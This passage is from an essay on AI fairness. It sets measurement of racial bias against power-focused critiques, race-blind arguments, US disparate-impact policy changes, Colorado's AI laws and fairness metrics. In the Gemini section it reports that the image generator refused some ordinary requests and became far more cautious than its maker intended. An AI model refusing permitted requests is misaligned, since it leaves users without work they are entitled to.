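*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) extended the idea to the data that models learn from. The paper begins with Facebook, which enforced its real-name rule with software that flagged names with several words or unusual capital letters. In 2015 it emerged that hundreds of Indigenous North American users had lost their accounts.

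Someone taking the measurement approach might suspect that the training data contained too few Indigenous names, and would add more. Miceli and colleagues say this is "not wrong", but it leaves open what a real name is, who decides, and whether the platform needs the rule. With a better model, Facebook would still decide whose name was real, and people whose names were unusual in some other way could still lose their accounts. Facebook wouldn't need the model if it dropped the rule. However, a routine comparison of flagged names across groups could have revealed the problem before so many people lost their accounts.

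Miceli and colleagues make a similar point about the people who label data. These workers follow instructions from managers and clients, and may lose access to the work if they don't. Many researchers try to find and correct for labellers' personal biases, but a label that seems to show a worker's prejudice may reflect the client's definition instead.

### Why equal treatment may not be enough

A job applicant may find it harder to accuse a score of prejudice than a recruiter, because the score seems impartial. In *Race After Technology*, Benjamin (2019) uses the term "the New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, for technologies that reproduce existing inequities but that people regard as more objective or progressive than older forms of discrimination. E3W Review of Books' *Ruha Benjamin* explains that some of these designs explicitly amplify hierarchies,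 many ignore social divisions and so repeat them, and others aim to fix racial bias but do the opposite.

Neither ignoring race nor recognising it prevents this. Benjamin notes that some technology "sees" racial difference, sometimes in ways that seem to celebrate it, and is presented as more objective than a person. She therefore disagrees with supporters of the race-blind approach and also doubts many of the fixes engineers propose.

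Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, traces problems in fairness research to habits she thinks it inherited from American antidiscrimination law, including the search for a culprit. She draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that the Supreme Court had come to require victims to identify a blameworthy person and a narrow chain of cause and effect, so the law could not address social conditions that nobody in particular had caused. In her view, engineers who look for "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" instead of a blameworthy person are still looking for a single source.

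The law has also tended to consider one kind of disadvantage at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that courts compared Black women with Black men in race discrimination cases and with White women in sex discrimination cases, so they could miss discrimination specific to Black women. Researchers have since developed methods that check fairness across many subgroups. Hoffmann calls this an improvement but says it still leaves out how institutions create those categories and produce advantage as well as disadvantage.

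She illustrates the point about advantage with error rates. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people in each of two equally large groups, so the false positive rates are equal. If people in the richer group have the time and money to get 60 of those decisions overturned, and people in the poorer group manage only 20, then 40 richer people and 80 poorer people remain wrongly flagged. An auditor could measure this unequal harm by following cases through to the end of the appeals, so the example counts against measuring only the software's output, not against measurement in general.

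Finally, Hoffmann objects to the law's focus on rights, opportunities and resources. A right to enter a building doesn't help a wheelchair user if there is no ramp. The demeaning search results for "black girls" that the scholar Safiya Noble documented harm people's dignity in a way that compensation can't repair. Hoffmann also says this focus has not worked for the people at the bottom of society, and cites mass incarceration and growing racial wealth gaps. This is weaker evidence, because those gaps might have been wider without antidiscrimination law. She accepts that rights, opportunities and resources can be part of a solution, and says she is not offering "some fatal diagnosis".

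### The argument in steps

These writers share an argument that we can set out as follows:

1. A fairly small number of companies, public agencies and funders decide whether AI systems exist and what they are for, and the people subject to the systems rarely have a say.
2. Those decisions cause much of the harm that AI does to racial groups, including harm that would remain if a system treated every group equally.
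3. Researchers who measure and correct bias usually take those decisions as given.
4. Their work draws attention away from the decisions, or makes people more willing to accept them.
5. Whoever exercises power over others owes them a justification and a way to object, even if the results are good and equal.
6. Therefore, researchers and regulators should first ask who controls, funds and benefits from a system, and should treat bias as one symptom.

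Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, although step 2 also relies on a moral judgement about what counts as harm. Step 5 is moral. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) defends a similar claim, that the exercise of power is open to objection in itself, even when its goals are noble. To test intuitions about this, Narayanan asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people because of a risk score would still mean jailing them for what they might do, and people have long disagreed about whether a state may do that.

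The claim about diverted attention is the hardest to establish. Narayanan observes that many scholars assert or imply that small improvements forestall deeper reform, and that this is hard to test. Some evidence supports the claim, since vendors of hiring tools have used bias audits as publicity without having to show that the tools work. However, the discovery of gender bias in a résumé screener led Amazon to abandon it altogether, which is the result that critics of bias research often want.

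Without step 4, the argument supports asking about power alongside measuring unfair outcomes, but not asking about power *first*. Many people who run audits could accept this more modest conclusion.

### What supporters want, and where they disagree

Some supporters mainly want to hold the organisations that already build AI accountable. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, argues that ethicists should worry less about aligning AI systems with human values and more about aligning the companies behind them, through regulation by a democratic state. For pretrial risk scores, this might mean requiring the vendor to publish evidence that its tool works and letting defendants challenge their scores.

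Others want to shift control to the people affected. Kalluri calls on researchers to create systems with affected communities. Miceli and colleagues want developers to treat data workers as allies whose disagreement can reveal faults in a dataset. In the pretrial case, people who have been through the courts might help decide what the score predicts, or whether judges should see a score at all.

Abolitionists want to end some systems. Movva concludes that pretrial risk scores are unethical and that researchers should study how the justice system criminalises communities instead of how risky individuals are. Civil rights groups that oppose these scores have fought their adoption in new places and asked for mitigation where courts already use them. Powles and Nissenbaum also demand accountability while keeping the option of stopping a system.

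These aims can conflict. A tool with published evidence and an appeals process is easier to defend, so an abolitionist may prefer that nobody improve it. Participation carries a similar risk. Hoffmann argues in *Terms of Inclusion* (2020) that talk of inclusion lets technology's promoters apologise and promise to "do better" without threatening the business. Affected people may also want a system that abolitionists reject. Mühlhoff acknowledges that many people use AI services because they benefit from them, while the harms are often visible only across society as a whole. If residents voted to keep a risk tool, someone who favours community control, unlike an abolitionist, would have reason to accept the result.

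The case for abolition also depends on what would replace the system. Narayanan cites a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which risk predictions could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, and reduced racial disparities. If that is right, removing the tools and leaving the decision to judges could keep more Black defendants in jail. Movva replies that nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, and that arrest records partly reflect how police behave. The researchers used statistical methods to estimate what detained people would have done, but better estimates of arrests would still partly reflect police behavior. Narayanan also describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded that no existing tool can identify people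 whose risk is high enough to justify detention. That is an argument against detaining people on predicted risk at all, whether software or a judge makes the prediction.

Supporters also give different accounts of where the power comes from. Benjamin treats race as central. According to Kelvin Smith Library's summary of her book, she presents race itself as a kind of technology, designed to stratify people. Kate Crawford pays more attention to labour and materials. In MIT Technology Review's *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power* (2021), she describes AI as a product of minerals and human work. Mühlhoff calls AI an extension of historical colonialism, driven by capital in the Global North, and says it creates forms of exploitation that don't always fit the categories of racism, sexism and class. Hoffmann follows Crenshaw in asking how hierarchies work together, without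 putting one first.

The choice affects what a researcher looks for. In the Facebook case, someone who starts with race would ask whose names the company treats as normal. Someone who starts with economics would ask what the company gains from knowing users' real names. A researcher interested in colonial history would ask why an American company has authority over Indigenous names at all. A researcher can ask all three questions, but a remedy for one problem may leave another in place. Paying data workers more, for instance, would not help people whose names the software rejects.

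### Is "power" too vague?

Two auditors with the same records will agree that the ratio of a tool's pass rates between two groups is 84%. Nobody has a comparable number for how much power a tool shifts, and a manager told that a product "shifts power" may not know what to change. Even *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane et al., 2022), which argues that power structures should be central, accepts that mathematical definitions of fairness may reduce vagueness.

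One reply is that "bias" is also vague until someone picks a metric. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), which offers guidance for product managers, calls the term "ambiguous at best and unworkable at worst" for engineers because it has so many mathematical definitions. It uses Kalluri's question instead, and recommends that companies discuss what they are and aren't willing to do. But the vagueness of "bias" doesn't make "power" precise, and such a discussion could end without any change to the product.

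A better reply breaks power down into particular decisions. Mühlhoff suggests asking who benefits, who gains power, who is listened to and what business model drives the product. For the call-centre tool, we can ask who can cancel the contract, who chose the label, whether applicants know they have a score, and how many appeals succeed. Two investigators with access to the company could agree on the answers, and managers could change each of them.

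We still can't tell from these facts which arrangement is best. When control passes from 500 recruiters to one vendor, one mistake or one choice of fairness metric affects far more people, a concern Lazar raises about AI generally. But one vendor is also easier to inspect than 500 recruiters. To choose between them, we need a view about when power is legitimate, and Kalluri's question doesn't include one. The measurement approach has a similar gap, since measuring errors doesn't establish which ones are worse.

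### Does the power approach throw away useful tools?

Technology companies have often used the language of ethics to avoid regulation, a practice known as ethics washing. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that critics have overreacted by treating ethics itself as a sham. In this "ethics bashing", she says, critics wrongly take moral philosophy for a public relations exercise, see it as an alternative to political organising, or dismiss it as an academic pastime. Examples of the attitude include MIT Technology Review's headline instruction to stop talking about AI ethics and Tafani's claim, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, that such narratives are a way to escape legal regulation while business continues as usual.

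Bietti treats moral philosophy as a method for questioning any practice and comparing policies, including those that companies would rather not discuss. Supporters of the power approach also need moral philosophy, because showing who controls a system doesn't show that anyone has been wronged. To object to concentrated power, they need a moral premise like step 5.

Mühlhoff criticises the ethics guidelines and toolkits that companies commission. He wants philosophers to examine the interests behind a technology first and then make moral judgements about it, and he warns colleagues not to get stuck in criticism. But he goes too far when he says that researchers who detect biases or measure fairness are providing "a welcome (free) service to the industry". The audit by Obermeyer and colleagues was useful to the health-care industry, but it also showed the public what a company had trained its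 algorithm to predict. People who want to contest a system will often need findings like that.

Miceli and colleagues are more careful. They write that efforts to design "debiased" systems "are not bad" and call for dialogue and cooperation between people who study bias and people who study power. Their suggestions for documenting datasets show how this could work. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used template, includes a question about whether a dataset identifies groups, for example by race. Miceli and colleagues would also record how workers matched each person to a category and who instructed them. An auditor who found a racial gap could then check whether those instructions caused it and would know who could change them.

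## The case against adjusting AI systems by race

Supporters of the race-blind approach judge an AI system by whether it treated anyone differently because of race. If it did not, they see nothing to correct, even if one group did much worse. An auditor who traces a racial gap to a labelling instruction, by contrast, usually wants someone to change the instruction.

Supporters of this approach argue that employers should judge each applicant as an individual. A woman's race is no evidence of how well she will answer phones at the call centre. If the managers mark her down for it, hiring other people of her race doesn't answer her complaint. This holds whatever her race, so supporters object just as much to language models that favour Black-coded names as to those that favour White-coded ones.

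They argue that adjusting a system to change group results creates complaints like hers where there were none. At the pass mark of 75, the call-centre tool sent 100 of 500 White applicants and 24 of 200 Black applicants to interview. Suppose the company has time for only 124 interviews and wants to satisfy the four-fifths rule. It could set a lower mark for Black applicants and a higher one for White applicants, and interview 93 White and 31 Black people. The Black pass rate would rise from 60% to 83% of the White pass rate. But seven White applicants would lose interviews to seven Black applicants who scored lower, and the company could give those White applicants no reason except race.

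The fullest official version of this argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the rest of the US executive branch. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and White firefighters did better on it than others. The city feared a disparate-impact suit if it used the results, so it discarded them and denied promotion to firefighters who had earned it. The Office argues that many employers face this pressure because nearly every job qualification has an unequal effect on some group.

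### Changing the rule for everyone

Most supporters of measurement would start by dropping an irrelevant question or predicting a better label, not by setting separate pass marks. Every applicant would then still face the same rule, but the Office of Legal Counsel objects to some of these changes too. It argues that an employer discriminates even with a neutral rule if it chose the rule for "the purpose of altering racial balance". It cites a 2026 voting-rights decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, and Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. This part of the argument has thinner support than the objection to separate marks, because a dissent isn't law and the voting case was about drawing electoral districts.

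Suppose a vendor has two models that predict job performance equally well. The first passes 20% of White applicants and 12% of Black applicants, while the second passes 19% and 16%. If the vendor picks the second because its gap is smaller, some White applicants who would have passed under the first will fail. They face the same rule as everyone else, but the vendor chose that rule with race in mind. Whether this wrongs them depends on whether they can claim only to face the same rule as others, or also that nobody considered race when choosing it. The second claim is hard to defend when the models are equally good, since no applicant was entitled to the first model rather than the second.

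The race-blind approach also has difficulty with systems that never use race, such as the health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Someone who cares only about fairness to individuals can still condemn the tool, because it gave equally ill people different scores. But the researchers found the fault by comparing patients by race, so people who want race-blind systems have their own reason to collect data on race. The Office accepts part of this point, since it would let courts use unequal results as evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose.

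### Gemini's images of people

Supporters of the race-blind approach also argue that tuning text and image generators by race imposes the makers' politics on every user. The best-known case is the image generator in Gemini, Google's chatbot.

Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained in February 2024 that someone who asks for pictures of football players, or of a person walking a dog, may not want everyone shown to have the same ethnicity. But the software also varied race when that did not fit the request. Users posted pictures it had made of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. The software also refused some ordinary requests, including some for pictures of White people.

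Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. Raghavan wrote the next day that the tuning had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range of people, and that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended. Google began restoring the feature that August with a new image model, first for paying customers. Raghavan's explanation did not include the model's instructions, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the later improvement came from changed instructions and how much from a better model.

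Google called this a mistake in applying a reasonable aim, but the Trump administration thought the aim itself was wrong. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), says that "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It blames training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

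The critics are plainly right about the Founding Fathers, because what they looked like is a matter of historical record. A user who asks for a White vet or a Black teacher has also specified the race, but a user who asks for "a doctor" has not. If 90 of every 100 doctors in the training pictures are White, an untuned model may show about the same proportion. A model that matched the doctors of the United States would show fewer White doctors, and one that matched the doctors of Nigeria would show hardly any. Google has to choose one of these or leave the choice to whoever took the training pictures, and none of these options is blind to race. The complaint about politics is still fair, because Google made the choice for all its users without telling them. Supporters of the power approach would make the same complaint.

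Trump's order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful, and developers must not build in ideological judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Contracts must let an agency charge the vendor for removing a model that breaks the rules. The order defines language models as models that answer in natural language, so it does not automatically cover an image generator like the one it describes. It left the budget office to decide when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

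Disclosure is a sensible answer to the Gemini problem. Much of the rest of the order is itself ideological, because it lists "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological. Whether these concepts describe the world accurately is a question of evidence, which the order prejudges. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that neutrality in AI models is "really just unworkable" and that laboratories would change their models' output to suit the politics of the day. The government can make them do so. It is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios (2025) noted when Trump signed the order.

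### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Three months earlier, on 23 April 2025, Trump had signed Executive Order 14281, on disparate impact. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and to review pending cases and past settlements that relied on them. It also told the attorney general to repeal or amend such rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers schools, hospitals and other bodies that receive federal money.

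Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI. Agencies added it by regulation, so they could remove it quickly. The Justice Department published its repeal in December 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026, and will no longer treat a school policy as discriminatory because it harms one group more than others, unless the school intended the harm (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens can't sue over unintended disparities under Title VI. So if a school's software wrongly flags Black pupils more often, a parent who can't prove intent can now do little with that statistic under Title VI.

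Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Act that covers work, in 1991. The Supreme Court had already recognised it under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The president can't repeal a statute, so the administration has reinterpreted Title VII. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether her agency's reading was constitutional, and on 9 June 2026 the Office replied that it was not. A week earlier, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Supreme Court had called the Constitution "color-blind" for the first time.

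A disparate-impact case has three steps, and the Office would make each one harder for the worker.

| Step | The statute | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity | The worker must also offer facts about the cause from the start, and show that nothing outside the practice produced the disparity |
| 2 | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar practices are job-related; the employer needs only a rational business purpose |
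| 3 | The worker shows that the employer refused an alternative with less impact | The alternative must serve the employer equally well, including on cost |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress required employers to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, and a court that presumes this relieves the employer of most of that burden. The pymetrics study shows how the third row would affect applicants rejected by AI. Even with the vendor's records, Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. A rejected applicant has little chance of doing so before a court orders the vendor to hand over those records.

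On 30 June the EEOC withdrew two nearly 40-year-old documents (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026)). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, saying they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October the EEOC voted to drop its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026)).

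The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines on hiring tests, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines date from 1978 and contain the four-fifths rule. They treat a test with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by gathering evidence that it measures something the job requires.

### The civil rights lawyers' reply

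Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, answered the Office in September 2026 in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that the statute protects workers of every race and forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer can keep a test that measures what the job needs if no alternative is less discriminatory. She also argues that *Callais* concerned deliberate, race-based redistricting, which has little in common with a rule about whether tests are job-related.

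She is right about what the statute forbids, and *Ricci* supports her. New Haven lost because the Supreme Court held that the city had no strong basis for believing it would have been liable if it had kept the exam. Courts were therefore already stopping employers from discarding a fair test because of its racial results. But she goes too far in saying that the Office has no evidence that the law pushes employers towards favouring some groups. New Haven felt that pressure, and validating a test costs money, so a cautious employer may find it cheaper to adjust the results. Pymetrics trained its models to avoid adverse impact before any court asked it to.

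Her best argument is that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal incentives for employers to check that automated hiring systems do what their vendors advertise. She gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women, many of whom had already done such work successfully, because of a test it could not connect to the job. The EEOC won relief for the women in 2021. Race-blind principles give no reason to defend such a test. Someone who wants employers to judge individuals on merit should want evidence that a score measures merit, and the Office's presumption would let many employers use scores without that evidence.

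Employers who rely on the opinion also take a risk. It "binds only the EEOC", says the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and is neither a court ruling nor a new statute. It leaves private suits and state laws in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

### Colorado's two laws

The administration has therefore pressured states too. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, in 2024. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), it would have required employers that use AI to run risk-management programmes, assess the likely effects of their systems and review them every year. It exempted systems designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

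Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities and by excusing discrimination that promotes diversity. The diversity exemption was the weaker part of the law, because whether a discriminatory system was allowed depended on which groups it favoured. The duty to prevent disparities is easier to defend, since a company could often meet it by removing an irrelevant input for everyone.

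No judge has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement at the request of both sides, including Colorado's attorney general (Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*). The legislature then replaced the law before it took effect. The Senate passed the new version 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The new law, SB 26-189, contains much less about discrimination. From 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when they use software that materially influences a decision about a job, a loan, housing or similar matters. They must give anyone who gets a bad result a plain description of the software's role within 30 days. That person can also correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties,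 and until 2030 must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The law also sets out how developers and their customers share fault when someone sues for discrimination under existing law.

The state published draft rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to comply. The attorney general has promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In late November the law was still due to start on time, according to *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The lawsuit may continue, because xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction.

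### Mobley's case without the government

Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as Derek Mobley has done against Workday. In July 2024 Judge Lin dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but let his disparate-impact claims continue. Without them, the federal part of his case would probably have ended, since he had no evidence that Workday intended to discriminate. In May 2025, a few weeks after Trump's order, she allowed applicants over 40 across the country to join his age claim, so the best-known lawsuit over racial bias in hiring software has so far gone furthest on age.

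The Office's opinion doesn't bind Judge Lin, though Workday's lawyers can cite it. If she adopted its reading, Mobley would have to show that Workday's scoring itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed. He also has claims under California law, which the opinion doesn't address. But to win a race claim under federal or California law without proving intent, he will need figures comparing how applicants of different races fared, and Workday and its customers hold most of that evidence.

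### Measurement after the retreat

Supporters of the power approach could have predicted much of this. They argue that measuring a gap changes nothing unless someone with authority acts on it, and between April 2025 and October 2026 federal agencies stopped acting, although no one had shown that the measurements were wrong. The government is also giving up some of its ability to measure gaps. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their workers by race, sex and type of job. Morrissette (2026) opposed this in an opinion article, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. Auditors could still test hiring tools without the report, because it covers employees rather than applicants, but they would lose a way to see whom companies ended up employing.

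The same events are evidence against the claim that work on bias is an easy concession for companies. xAI and the federal government went to court to stop a state from requiring it. One lawsuit doesn't show what the whole industry wants, and xAI also objected on free speech grounds. Still, it's hard to explain why they fought a duty to prevent disparities if that duty didn't affect their power.

Rules about power are no safer when officials lose interest. Colorado's new law gives people notice and a way to object, which supporters of the power approach have long asked for, and the Chamber is already trying to delay it. The law doesn't give anyone the right to refuse automated scoring, and it drops the duty to look for disparities. A Black applicant in Denver may learn that software helped to reject her, and a human reviewer may reconsider her file. But she will not learn from either the notice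 or the review whether the software rejects Black applicants more often, which she would need to know to bring a disparate-impact claim.

In an essay in the collection *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues), Burrows asks employers both to test tools on their own data and monitor the effects after adoption, and to give workers influence over which tools their employers develop and adopt. Employers can do this whatever the EEOC decides, but they have less reason to when there are fewer federal investigations.

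## Can a fairness metric detect structural injustice?

An employer that tests a hiring tool on its own data can learn whether the tool treats equally qualified applicants alike, but not why one group has fewer qualifications to begin with. Critics call a disadvantage structural when many institutions, such as schools, landlords and police forces, produce it together, so that it can persist even if each decision looks fair. Supporters of the power approach say that fairness metrics miss this kind of injustice, and some of them have stated the claim mathematically, which makes it easier to check.

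### A fair lender and a wider gap

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, observe that most fairness metrics compare people of equal "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as repayment for a bank or productivity for an employer. They object that under such metrics, any inequality that merit explains counts as fair. The metrics also measure only treatment inside the system, not the system's effect on inequality in the wider population, and they compare groups with each other, so they don't measure inequality within a group.

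Suppose a bank has 120 loans to give. A hundred people from group A and a hundred from group B apply, and 80 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The bank could hold a lottery that gives each group 60 loans, or it could use software that predicts repayment perfectly. The results below assume that lottery winners repay at their group's average rate.

| | Lottery: group A | Lottery: group B | Predictor: group A | Predictor: group B |
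|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Borrowers who repay | 48 | 24 | 80 | 40 |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 80% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of reliable applicants refused | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of unreliable applicants approved | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The lottery has equal error rates but fails the test of equal predictive value, because its borrowers in group B repay half as often as those in group A. The predictor passes both tests but creates a gap of 40 loans between the groups where there was none.

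Demographic parity would detect this, since group B's approval rate is half of group A's, far below the four-fifths threshold. Kasy and Abebe acknowledge that such measures don't refer to merit, so their objection applies to the other metrics. The wider gap also doesn't prove that the lottery was better. The lottery made 48 loans to people who would not repay, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal would.

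The error rates don't show what produced the 80 and the 40. If group B's families have few savings because banks refused them mortgages a generation ago, a perfect predictor will correctly forecast the defaults that result. The metric also takes the base rate as given, although it depends partly on the bank's own terms. At a lower interest rate, perhaps 60 people in group B could repay.

To show what can happen outside the system, Kasy and Abebe imagine an employer who gets a subsidy for hiring from a disadvantaged group. In a version with four workers, the two from the advantaged group already have an income of 1 from elsewhere, and the two from the disadvantaged group have none. Each group has one productive and one unproductive worker, and a job adds 1 to a worker's income. With the subsidy, the employer hires both disadvantaged workers and the productive advantaged one, and the four incomes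 are 2, 1, 1 and 1. Without it, the employer hires only the two productive workers, and the incomes are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Abolishing the subsidy satisfies equal predictive value, because everyone hired is now productive, but it leaves one person with no income.

Enforcing a metric can also hurt people without helping anyone. Suppose the workers in one group are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to an employer, those in another are worth 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the employer hires everyone worth at least 1. The people hired from the first group are worth 2 on average, and those from the second are worth 1.5. If a regulator demands equal averages, the employer can comply by dismissing the two workers worth 1 in the second group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often make things worse for people in marginalised groups, and sometimes for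 every group.

Kasy and Abebe then applied their argument to the COMPAS data, treating a score above 4 as a flag. They estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under the original scores and under two alternatives. In the first, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In the second, they gave the top score to everyone who went on to reoffend within two years and the bottom score to everyone else.

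| | Flagged people who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Gap in days | Spread of the middle half of jail times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 days |
| Original scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 days |

Predictive value becomes more equal with each row. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the racial groups also increases at each step, but their figures show this only for the first. The gap in jail time nearly doubles when the adjustment by race is removed, then barely changes when prediction becomes perfect. Inequality among defendants as a whole grows sharply in that second step. The simulation therefore supports the narrower claim that a score can become perfectly fair by this metric and still leave a racial gap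 of 23 days in jail time. The jail times are estimates that depend on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that the score was as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

### Whose welfare a decision implies

Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose what an algorithm aims at, and they propose a way to put a number on it. Imagine someone who wants to do as much good as possible but cares more about some people than others. That person would spend money on someone only if

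weight × gain > cost

where the gain is how much the decision improves that person's life and the weight is how much their gains count. An auditor can run this backwards, starting from the decisions and working out which weights would justify them.

Suppose a loan costs a bank $1,000 to provide. The bank lends to a homeowner who gains $500 from the loan, and refuses a market trader who would have gained $2,000. Lending to the homeowner makes sense only if the bank gives each dollar of the homeowner's gain a weight above 2, and refusing the trader makes sense only if the trader's weight is below 0.5. The bank is acting as if a dollar gained by the homeowner were worth more than four times a dollar gained by the trader. Kasy and Abebe suggest treating these weights as one measure of people's effective social power.

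The power approach has lacked a quantity on which two auditors could agree, and the method provides one. But it measures whom the decisions favour, not who made them. A bank whose customers voted on its lending rules could have the same weights as one whose owner wrote them alone. The auditor must also estimate what each person would have gained, including the people the bank refused, which is much harder than counting approvals.

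*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers a decision-maker whose own goal is to reduce inequality. This removes the conflict between aims, but few banks or employers have that goal.

### Can anyone switch a person's race?

Another approach, which Kusner and Loftus prefer, uses causal models to try to build structural causes into the metric. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes one such method by a researcher named Helwegen. The method requires a model's result to stay the same when someone changes a person's background in the data from non-Western to Western. Helwegen looked for organisations willing to test it, and the City of Amsterdam responded.

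Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that it makes no sense to imagine changing a person's sex while holding other facts about them fixed. Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within individual departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl diagrams this with two arrows from sex to admission, one direct and one that goes through the choice of department. In his diagram, only the direct arrow represents intentional discrimination. To measure it, a researcher imagines changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed.

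That works only if each arrow is a separate mechanism that someone could change without disturbing the others, an assumption known as modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex or race works like this. In their view, being a woman in a given society partly consists in things like which subjects people expect you to study. These facts make up the category, so a researcher who treats them as effects of some bodily trait has misdescribed it. The same goes for race. If a researcher takes the file of a Black man from a segregated neighbourhood and changes only the entry for race, the new file keeps his address, school and arrest record. It doesn't describe the life of a typical white man or show how the system would have treated one.

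They add that most interpretations of audit studies make the same mistake. This criticism would apply to tests in which researchers change the name on a résumé and report the effect of race. Such tests are still useful for measuring something narrower, how an employer or a model responds to a name, but they can't measure what happened to the applicant before there was a résumé.

Hanna and colleagues make a related objection to treating race as a fixed attribute, using the COMPAS dispute as an example. The defendants' races came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which listed "Hispanic" as a race although the census does not. One of the ProPublica reporters told them he didn't know how the county had classified people, so thousands of calculations about COMPAS use racial classifications that nobody has fully explained. They also cite the sociologist Pamela Oliver, who found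 that a person's race can change from one record to another within a single jurisdiction.

Benthall and Haynes proposed letting software infer new, race-like categories from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues reply that this sidesteps the problem, because people sort one another by race and the sorting has consequences. They don't conclude that researchers should drop the race column from their data.

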